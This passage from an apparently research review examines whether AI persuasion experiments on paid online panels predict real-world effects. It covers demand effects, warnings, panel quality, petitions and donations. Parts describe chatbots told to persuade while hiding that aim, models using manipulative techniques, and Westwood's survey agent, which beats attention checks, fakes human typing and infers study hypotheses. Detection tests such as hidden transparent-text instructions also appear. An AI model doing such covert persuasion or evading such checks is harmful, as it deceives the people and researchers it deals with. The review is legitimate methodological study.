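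If participants moved their sliders mainly to please the researchers, a card stating the desired position should have made that easier and increased the reported change. Instead, the reported change fell by half. This is good evidence against the simplest demand explanation, but several other kinds of demand effect remain possible.

The experiment measures only the card's net effect. If the card led some participants to oblige, raising the average by 3 points, and others to resist, lowering it by 10, the net change would be −7, about what the study found. The result would be the same if nobody obliged and resistance lowered the average by 7 points.

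Many participants who did not see the disclosure also noticed that somebody was trying to persuade them. They scored about 4.6 on a seven-point scale of this awareness, and the disclosure raised the score by only about 0.6. If participants who wanted to please the researchers had already guessed which way they were being persuaded, the disclosure gave them no new reason to change their answers. Their demand effect would then be equally large in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

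The card also reveals the chatbot's aim, which isn't the same as the researchers' hypothesis. Somebody who reads a prominent warning may conclude that the study is about whether warnings work. The researchers had predicted that this disclosure would reduce persuasion, so Orne's good subject would have resisted the chatbot to help them. In that case, part of the reduction would be a demand effect.

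Participants' behaviour during the chat makes genuine resistance the more likely explanation. In the group that saw the instructions, 15.5 per cent explicitly disagreed, using phrases such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1 per cent of those who saw no disclosure. The group that saw the instructions also stayed in the chat slightly longer. Arguing with a chatbot takes more effort than adjusting a slider, so participants are less likely to do it just to please a researcher. However, people who will add up digits for five hours at a researcher's request might make that effort too.

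The 6.3 points that remained after the disclosure also cannot be treated as an estimate free of demand effects. The study had no group that chatted about something neutral, so all three averages are simple before-and-after changes, which include any shift that came from participants reconsidering their answers.

### A general warning and a specific one

Participants who want to please researchers need to know which direction the researchers want opinions to move. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of that knowledge. Its two American studies, with 3,208 people in total, used CloudResearch Connect, another paid panel. Before the chat, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to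 persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. Nothing in the warning indicated that this particular chatbot would do so.

In the second study, another group read the same warning and were also told that the chatbot had been instructed to make them agree, or disagree, with a named proposition. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, so knowing the direction did not make people more compliant on balance. But the interval around each estimate runs from about zero to nearly seven points, so the study could easily have missed a demand effect of a point or two.

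Across both studies, the warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1 per cent (interval 36.8 to 59.5). Participants' trust in AI in general fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance. The warnings may have reduced persuasion itself by more than 48 per cent. Extreme first answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, and because the chatbot usually argued against the participant's starting position, this drift would usually be counted as persuasion. A warning about AI wouldn't prevent the drift.

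### Forecasts for warier users

People outside a study may be more suspicious of a chatbot than panel members are. Participants use it in a university survey with a consent form and could reasonably assume that somebody has checked it, whereas a voter may first try it after months of hearing that AI companies favour the other party.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested on 2,144 Americans recruited through Prolific whether ChatGPT is less persuasive when people suspect it of political bias. All held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to correct the belief in three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they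 opposed. The strongest version of this message added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without any message, and by 0.86 points with the strongest message, which therefore reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (interval 16 to 40). The suspicious participants wrote more and argued more, as in the British disclosure experiment. A neutral caution that AI systems can be biased had less effect than the partisan messages.

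A 28 per cent reduction would lower the British average of 9.4 points to about 6.8, and a 48 per cent reduction would lower it to about 4.9. These figures are rough because the studies differ in country, topic and measure. The correction for wariness is also separate from the one for demand, since a demand effect means that some of the measured persuasion never happened, while wariness means that real persuasion in the experiment would be weaker among more suspicious people.

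The correction applies better to a campaign chatbot that has to name its sponsor than to a familiar assistant, whose users may be less wary than panel members. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to disclosures and stop reacting to them. Warnings seem to matter less in shopping, perhaps because people don't mind a sales pitch for something they already wanted. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the researchers told participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled these as sponsored. Even so, 55.5 per cent picked a promoted product, only slightly fewer than without the notice.

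An operator could avoid suspicion by hiding the persuasion, but this would probably make it much less effective. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a covert assistant shifted views by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for one overt conversation in a survey experiment.

### Labels that identify only the author

Telling people that a message comes from an AI has far less effect than telling them what the AI is for. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The effect with an AI label was 0.11 points larger than with no label (interval 1.73 smaller to 1.96 larger) and 1.04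 points smaller than with a label naming a human policy expert (interval 2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger).

The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is a more demanding test than the British disclosure experiment, where 98 per cent of people without a label knew they had been talking to an AI. Only 31 per cent of Gallegos and colleagues' participants without a label thought an AI had written the message, so most people learned something new from the label. Older participants, however, responded about 3 points less well to the AI label than to the human one.

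Conversations give the same result. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued with 955 participants against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief that each of them held. The researchers described the chatbot to some participants as an AI and to others as an expert. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two descriptions. More people quit when they thought they were talking to an expert, but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who quit had changed their mind.

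A forecaster therefore has little reason to lower a panel estimate just because a law requires an AI label. The label could still discourage people from reading a message or starting a conversation in the first place, but none of these studies measured that.

### How much demand could explain

The earlier tests give a rough idea of how large a demand effect could be. In the disclosure experiment, which used the same 0–100 ratings as the British studies, one standard deviation of the final ratings was about 27 points. If participants get no stronger a hint of the researchers' wishes from a persuasive chat than from the mild wording used by de Quidt and colleagues, demand would contribute at most about 0.13 standard deviations, or 3.5 points, which is a little over a third of the 9.4-point average effect. Mummolo and Peterson's worst case implies a share between a tenth and a seventh.

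Less favourable assumptions give much larger numbers. The meta-analytic average of 0.21 SD would be nearly 6 points. The 0.6 SD gap from the strong wording would be 16 points, which is more than the whole effect. Participants can evidently produce changes as large as those in chatbot studies if they are eager enough to please the researchers.

But demand effects that large don't fit the pattern of the chatbot results. The weakest model in the British experiments had the same task as the others and moved opinion by only about one point, although it may also have made its purpose less obvious. Chatbots that supplied facts did better than chatbots that tried to persuade by other means. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a contest between AI and professional persuaders in which participants did not know which kind of partner they had, and the AI still won.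 Participants who were just being obliging would have had no reason to favour the better arguments. It is also hard to explain effects that last for months, or donations of real money, as politeness.

Participants saying what researchers want to hear plausibly accounts for between none and a third of the average measured effect, probably towards the lower end. The upper figure depends on results from economic games, so it could be wrong for political opinions.

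Researchers could run the missing experiment cheaply by adding the two nudges of de Quidt and colleagues to an ordinary chatbot study, in both the persuasive and the neutral group, and measuring how much the ratings change. They could also show everyone the chatbot's instructions and tell a random half that the researchers expect this warning to fail. If those participants resisted just as much as the others, it would be much harder to explain the halving of persuasion as a wish to help the researchers.

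## Who joins paid panels and how closely they pay attention

Sincere answers can still mislead a forecaster if the participants are unusual, and members of paid panels are unusual at least in how much practice they have at answering questions. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected the Prolific records of 408 members in Britain, Canada and the United States. These members entered an average of more than 1,700 tasks each between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers had recruited established members, which may have raised the average.

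Panel members can differ from the public in ways that don't change a chatbot's effect on them. For example, a panel made up entirely of left-handed people would still produce an accurate estimate of the effect if left-handed people are as easy to persuade as everyone else.

### When an unusual sample gives the wrong effect

Suppose a chatbot moves people who enjoy written argument by 12 points and everyone else by 4. Three quarters of the panel enjoy written argument, but only a quarter of the public do. (All these numbers are invented.) The average effects are:

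*panel: 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10 points*

*public: 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 points*

The panel estimate overstates the effect by 4 points, which is the difference between the two shares (0.5) multiplied by the difference between the two effects (8 points). If either difference were zero, the panel estimate would be correct.

A researcher who had asked participants whether they enjoy written argument could calculate the second line from the panel data alone by reweighting, which means weighting each group by its share of the public. Reweighting by age or sex would do little unless age or sex were correlated with enjoying written argument. Reweighting also can't correct for a group that is missing from the panel, because there is no measured effect for that group.

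### Experiments repeated on national samples

Researchers can check whether a sample's peculiarities affect the results by running the same experiment on two kinds of sample. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) reanalysed 27 pairs of American survey experiments. One experiment in each pair used a nationally representative sample, usually from a panel that recruits people through randomly chosen telephone numbers or addresses and provides internet access to those who lack it. The other followed the same protocol on Mechanical Turk, where workers sign themselves up.

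Earlier work had shown that the average effects in these pairs matched well. Coppock and colleagues tested whether the effects also matched within 16 subgroups, such as women, Republicans or people over 60. The two samples gave significantly different effects in 59 of the 393 comparisons (15 per cent). If the true effects were identical, chance would produce about 20 such differences. The two samples never gave significant effects in opposite directions.

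For each subgroup, the researchers also fitted a line relating the effects in the national samples to those on Mechanical Turk. A slope of 1 would mean that the effects rose and fell by the same amount in both. The slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.01, and 15 of the 16 were below 1, which may mean that Mechanical Turk slightly exaggerated the effects. However, the subgroups overlap, and nearly all the margins of error include 1.

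Such a close match could arise because a treatment has much the same effect on everybody, or because its effect varies in ways unrelated to who joins a panel. Coppock and colleagues favour the first explanation because the subgroup effects within each experiment clustered tightly around that experiment's average. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* (2026) lowers the number of observations in the analysis from 101,745 to 69,599, because the published total counted everyone in each survey wave. The correction does not change any estimates.

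This is good evidence that a panel's mix of ages, parties and education levels won't make a forecast much less accurate. It is weaker evidence about other differences. Random recruitment reaches people who would never have looked for a panel, but many of them decline the invitation, and comparisons of this kind can't include people who join no panel.

The treatments in most survey experiments also differ from a chatbot conversation because every participant in a group sees the same short text or question. A chatbot's replies depend on what the participant types, so someone who asks follow-up questions receives more arguments, and more relevant ones, than someone who types "ok". Traits such as curiosity or patience could therefore matter more in a nine-minute chat than in reading a paragraph. Coppock and colleagues say that they held the treatment, the outcome and the setting constant and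 varied only the people.

In chatbot experiments, some groups shifted more than others, including opponents in Britain and people who trusted AI in the American election study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested 14 traits and found that only two changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed and among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). But a trait that made people easier for both humans and AI to persuade could leave the lead unchanged, because the lead is the difference between the two effects.

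Few researchers have repeated a chatbot conversation with different samples. However, Chen and colleagues compared Prolific participants with people they reached through Meta's ads, and in the eight-week experiment of 2026, both Prolific users and registered voters talked with a chatbot about universal basic income.

The population a panel should resemble also depends on the forecast. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 500 Prolific members how often they used ChatGPT, 63 per cent said at least once a week. A panel this familiar with chatbots may poorly represent an electorate that includes many people who never use one, but it is more suitable for a forecast about the users of a popular assistant.

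### How attention changes the average

Some panel members hardly read what they are paid to read. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot moves people who read its messages by 12 points and has no effect on people who don't. If 80 per cent of a paid panel read the messages, the experiment will find an average effect of 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 points. If only 30 per cent of people who open the same chat at home read them, the average effect there will be 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points.

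The panel result then understates the effect on an attentive reader by a fifth and overstates the average effect on people who open the chat at home by a factor of almost three. Adjusting the result upwards to account for careless participants makes sense when predicting the effect on a voter who has sought out the conversation and is reading closely, but not when predicting the average effect on everyone who taps a link.

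Paid participants seem to give chatbots a lot of time. In "AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue", the AI averaged 294 words per reply and between six and seven replies per conversation, or roughly 1,900 words, which takes about eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The median conversation in the study, counting those with human and AI partners, lasted 14 minutes, so a willing participant had time to read most of the AI's replies and type some answers.

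Less carefully managed panels can have a considerable share of careless participants. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer's (2026) study for the Pew Research Center, analysed a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed up for online polls. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 10 per cent said they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen per cent answered yes to at least one of the four questions. If those 18 per cent ignored a chatbot that moved everyone else by 12 points, the measured effect would be 9.8 points.

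Careless participants usually shrink a measured effect rather than create a false one. Someone who agrees with every statement will do so whether the chatbot tried to persuade them or talked about dogs, so such people add about the same amount to the average in both groups.

### Removing careless participants

Researchers often use attention checks, which are questions that anyone who is reading should answer correctly, and drop the people who fail. Dropping them is safe if the check comes before software assigns people to groups. If it comes afterwards, the treatment may affect who passes and make the remaining groups no longer comparable.

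Dropping participants who fail an attention check at the end of an experiment can make a chatbot that persuades nobody look persuasive. For example, half the participants in each group might support a policy and rate it 70, while the other half oppose it and rate it 30, so both groups average 50. If the chatbot's one-sided arguments annoy its opponents, half of them might stop reading and fail the check, while nobody in the control group fails. Dropping those who failed leaves two supporters for every opponent in the chatbot group and raises its average to about 57, so the chatbot appears to have moved opinion by almost 7 points.

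Adjusting for the ratings people gave before the chat would correct this error, because those ratings show who opposed the policy. The adjustment would not help if the people who stopped reading were more stubborn than others with the same first rating. The remaining participants would then be unusually easy to persuade, and researchers could not detect this from the data. Keeping everyone in the analysis is safer, although it somewhat dilutes the measured effect.

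The main AI persuasion studies did much of their screening before assigning people to groups, as they should. In the British experiments, for example, participants did the writing task before assignment. Some requirements can only apply afterward, such as the two-turn minimum in the study comparing AI and human persuaders. That study's control group also had to chat, so both groups faced a similar requirement, though uneven dropout could still bias the comparison.

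Screening participants before assigning them to groups keeps the comparison fair, but the result then applies only to the kind of people who pass the screening. The British experiments leave out people who are unwilling to do the writing task, and a political campaign using a chatbot would reach many such people.

Screening can also remove the wrong people. Mercer tested a commercial system that asks a few questions before a survey and found that it would have turned away nearly half of the sample. Restricting a panel to verified voters does not necessarily make it more careful. Pew tried keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a national file of registered voters. The share who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, which hardly any honest person would do, rose from 7 to 12 per cent, because many genuine participants had declined to give their address and some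 bogus ones had supplied details that matched.

### Differences between panels

Panels vary widely in quality, and most of the chatbot experiments have used one of the better ones. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), led by Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Panels that recruit their own members did better on nearly all measures than hybrid platforms, which did better than marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers. These differences were several times larger than any loss of data quality from AI.

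Prolific has a stake in that conclusion. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it funded the study, employs two of its authors and built the tool the study used to detect AI. The tool had made no errors in a trial on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but outside researchers can't examine the tool itself.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) is a more independent check by researchers who all work at universities. They tried 12 tests for AI on software agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. People often failed some of the tests, so the team kept only the five that nearly all people passed and many agents failed. One examines typing rhythm, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that software reads but people don't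 see.

| Source of participants | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

The samples are small, and Prolific's rate is not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate. Some of the people who failed will have pasted in text or looked up answers themselves rather than having an AI fill in the survey. Even so, a result from Mechanical Turk in 2026 deserves much less trust than one from Prolific. Coppock and colleagues collected their data years before chatbots could fill in surveys, so their findings are not affected.

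The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman traced apparent bots to people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Litman also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker accounts for sale. People who speak little English could hardly follow a long English conversation about carbon emissions, so they would dilute a chatbot's measured effect just as people who don't read would.

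### Participants who have done it all before

Even an honest and careful panel can be overused. Sehgal and colleagues report that Prolific had 53,504 active members in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2026. The three British persuasion studies of 2024 and 2025 had recruited 42,357 different people from the same country. Membership changes over time, so the two groups are not identical, but a large share of the British pool has probably argued with a researcher's chatbot at least once.

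New members are also hard to recruit in proportion to their numbers. Sehgal and colleagues opened a survey to 2,500 members regardless of their record, and people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were still underrepresented. Experienced members presumably watch for new studies and fill the places quickly.

Experience could raise or lower the measured effect, because people who have taken part before may read more efficiently, or may recognize the set-up and discount what the chatbot tells them. The evidence so far suggests that neither matters much. Many participants in "AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue" took part in several sessions, and the AI was also more persuasive than humans in their first session. The older GPT-4o had a steady effect across the three British studies, which also suggests that experience matters little. However, a first-time participant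 in these studies may already have completed hundreds of surveys on other subjects.

### Answers written by AI

An AI that completes surveys could do more harm than a careless person, because its answers look thoughtful. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent as a demonstration. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. The agent received a general prompt of about 500 words and a random demographic profile, and it kept a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent. A second layer of software read the survey page and entered the answers, with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

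Westwood gave the agent each of 20 standard attention checks 300 times. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. It never claimed an impossible experience such as visiting the moon. Westwood also gave it tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing code in the programming language Fortran. The agent declined 97.7 per cent of these, as a person would.

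Westwood also ran the AI agent through the study of attacks on democracies that Mummolo and Peterson had used to test demand effects, then asked it for the study's purpose. The agent guessed correctly in 85 per cent of trials in one version and 96 per cent in the other. Human participants often miss the hypothesis even when researchers state it. An AI that recognizes the hypothesis and answers to fit it could make a persuasive effect look larger, whereas a careless human would make it look smaller.

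Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the experiment shows less than the title of Westwood's paper suggests. They distinguish between a person who gets a chatbot's help with some answers, an agent that completes a survey when given the link, and an agent that stays on a panel for months under a false identity. Westwood tested only an agent that was given the link. Prolific and similar companies track their members' devices and behaviour across many studies, so an agent on a panel would need a believable history as well as good answers. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, but the distinction is sound.

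Some early evidence of AI agents on Prolific has also turned out to be weak. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their datasets because of unusual response times. Chetverikov argued in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual timing doesn't imply a bot. Van der Stigchel's team accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), though they still consider such studies vulnerable.

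Cost is another obstacle to using survey agents. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that the people who deploy these agents are trying to earn a few dollars. Zhang and colleagues gave an expert full knowledge of their tests, and the expert built an agent that passed every test it attempted. But the agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, and it took almost three times as long as a person. Falling prices could remove the cost obstacle.

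Estimates of how many panel participants get help from a chatbot vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people and found that under 10 per cent of responses on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk were AI-assisted. They found no AI agents operating a browser. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This is weaker evidence of AI use, since people also copy text for other reasons.

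Sehgal and colleagues matched people's ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records. All 408 volunteers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68 per cent had used it for a study at some point, though most of those did so rarely. ChatGPT contributed to only 1 per cent of the volunteers' 712,930 submissions, and 5 per cent of the volunteers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because the study missed help from other chatbots, which three quarters of the volunteers also used. Researchers who paid for the assisted submissions seldom noticed, and approved 99.6 per cent of them.

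AI-written responses can shrink or inflate an average effect, depending on what the AI writes. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) includes a simulation, cited by Sehgal and colleagues, in which AI help with 10 per cent of responses lowers an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 SD because those responses contribute nothing to it. If instead 1 per cent of participants in a chatbot experiment let an AI answer, and each reported a change 50 points too large, the average effect would rise by half a point, which is small compared with the 9.4 points in the British studies.

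But one per cent may be too low for chatbot experiments. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help in longer and better-paid tasks, and a persuasion study requires a long written conversation. Zhang and colleagues found a failure rate of 6.0 per cent on Prolific, compared with 2.4 per cent among people who took part in person. If AI answers accounted for the whole difference, the same 50-point exaggeration would add 1.8 points. On Mechanical Turk it would add about 19 points, enough to produce the whole British result even if nobody had been persuaded.

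## From stated opinions to petitions, donations and lasting change

A participant who reads carefully and answers honestly may still not act on a new opinion, or may no longer hold it a month later. Ratings given within minutes of a chat are useful to campaigns, charities and shops only if they predict signatures, donations and sales.

### Signing a real petition

Several researchers from the British policy experiments later measured actions directly. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with UK adults from Prolific. The first, in September 2025, had 8,000 responses, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950. The 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people.

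Software assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, such as one from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament on the risk of nuclear war or one from the civil liberties group Liberty on facial recognition. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it. Most then chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group chatted about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

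Afterwards, everyone had the chance to sign the petition. The researchers counted people as signing only if they opened a form, entered their first name, last name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization and clicked a button. The persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The first experiment also included three tests with money. Participants could donate any part of a study bonus, randomly set at £0.50, £1, £2 or £4, and the chat raised the average gift by 8 pence. They could also move the money they had generated from the petition's sponsor to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the chat raised the share who left it with the sponsor by 11.3 percentage points. The weakest result came from the most tedious task, clicking the screen up to 100 times to earn the sponsor 3 pence per click. The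 chat added only 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

A signature that brings a stream of campaign emails is better evidence of influence than a rating, but it has some of the same problems. The chatbot asked for the signature, and the study presented the form a moment later. Some of Orne's "good subjects" would presumably have signed to be cooperative. The control group had heard no appeal, and an ordinary message from the charity might have won some of the same signatures.

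Hackenburg and colleagues found effects similar to or larger than those in earlier petition experiments, including face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the earlier experiments varied a great deal.

AI has also affected real petitions by helping people write them. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions from Change.org to study the effect of adding an AI writing tool to the site. The tool changed the text of petitions but not their outcomes. This doesn't contradict the Prolific result, because a better-worded page is a much weaker treatment than a seven-minute conversation. But visitors to a petition site aren't paid to keep reading and can leave after one sentence.

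### Effects on opinion and effects on action

If people sign because a chatbot has changed their minds, the chatbots that change the most minds should also collect the most signatures. The first petition experiment tested 15 combinations of five models and three kinds of persuasive instructions. For each one, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

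These correlations compare chatbots, so participants who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign than those who didn't. The correlations are also imprecise. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 with only 15 combinations, and between about −0.6 and 0.8 with only eight strategies. Chance errors in the individual effects would also push both correlations towards zero.

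The comparisons between instructions are more convincing, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. In the first experiment, chatbots told to supply facts about the petition's subject raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for chatbots given other instructions, but they raised the signing rate by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, supplying facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot choose among all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

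From the ratings alone, a forecaster would have expected the factual chatbots in the first experiment to win almost three times as many additional signatures as the others. They would also have dismissed some strategies in the second experiment, where effects on support were as small as 0.02 SD, although every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. Attitude studies can therefore underestimate influence on behaviour as well as overestimate it. There is no fixed rate for converting the 9.4 points of the British policy experiments into signatures, let alone votes.

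Opinions moved mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from those who already supported it. The researchers checked that the difference in opinion change wasn't just because supporters had little room left to move on the rating scale. They compare the pattern to the difference between persuading voters and mobilizing them. A supporter of voting reform, for example, doesn't need another argument for it but may never have got round to signing anything.

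In the election experiments, the largest effects on opinion were among supporters of the other side, whom a campaign would struggle to recruit for a chat. For actions, the most responsive people are sympathizers, who are presumably the easiest to recruit. A campaign using a chatbot to mobilize its own supporters would still lose most of the panel effect because few of them would chat with it, but those who did would be the people most likely to respond.

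Belief and behaviour also diverged in a study of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of chatbot changed beliefs substantially. But the chatbots that argued against the theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while those that argued for it had little effect. A forecast based on beliefs alone would have exaggerated how much the chatbots arguing for the theory would lead people to spread it. The posts were never going to be published, so they are only a partial test of behaviour.

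Results from one subject or country may not apply to another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on topics in public policy, finance and health. After rating their beliefs, participants could commit to an action in principle and then commit money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between subjects and countries. The control group read one-sided information cards, so the experiment compared the chatbot with another form of persuasion, which is closer to the choice a real campaign faces. The researchers also counted the model's manipulative techniques, such as exploiting people's biases. How often it used them did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so reading a chatbot's transcripts cannot replace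 measuring what people do.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments on opinions and donations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions before and after a text chat with an AI, a human persuader or a neutral chatbot. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific members to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

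| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points, 0–100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific members | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

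Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from. The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could be due to chance.

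The researchers attribute the AI's lead to the number of checkable claims it fits into a conversation, about 37 on average. When they limited the AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made only about 12 claims per conversation, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

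The limit changed the length and speed of the AI's messages as well as the number of claims, so it's unclear which of the three mattered. But the number of claims doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. The limited AI made well over twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive.

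In the petition experiments, the most informative chatbots had no advantage in getting people to act. Even if the explanation is right for opinions, these experiments give no reason to extend it to actions. For the donation test, the researchers therefore instructed the AI to explain what an individual gift achieves instead.

### Donations from a £1 bonus

The fourth experiment assigned 2,888 people to chat with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, or with a chatbot about a neutral subject. Each participant could then give any part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which AppcoUK had raised money from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour.

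Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. By these revised figures, the AI was a little more than three times as effective as the canvassers, compared with almost three times in the first version of the paper, in June 2026. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. Because nobody could give more than £1, the additional donors can explain at most 6 pence of the AI's 14.7-pence lead, and the rest must have come from larger gifts.

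Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the paper overstates this result, because gifts of a fraction of a pound may not generalize to real donation decisions. Two features of the experiment support this criticism. Participants gave away money they had just received, so they didn't have to find a bank card or worry about next month's rent. The request also came immediately after the appeal, while ordinary donors can close the page and think about it. AppcoUK's earlier work for the charity raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors using their own money, or about £36.50 each, which is more than 170 times the AI's effect per person.

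The stakes weren't trivial to everyone. At the study's rate of about £12 an hour, £1 is five minutes' pay, or half of what a participant earned for a typical ten-minute conversation. In the first petition experiment, the extra gift averaged 12 pence among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, compared with 8 pence overall, so it didn't shrink as the sums grew. But even £4 is far less than £36.50.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the set-up. In the petition experiment, the chat raised giving by 4.9 per cent of the bonus, less than a quarter of the effect in the Save the Children experiment. The chatbots in that earlier experiment were mainly asking for a signature, with the donation secondary, and the two studies used different charities and models. A charity could reasonably conclude that an AI writes better fundraising messages than its canvassers do in a text chat, but it couldn't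 use the 21.3 pence or the threefold advantage to estimate what the AI would raise from its mailing list. Canvassers may also do better on a doorstep, where people can see and hear them.

### Choosing a book

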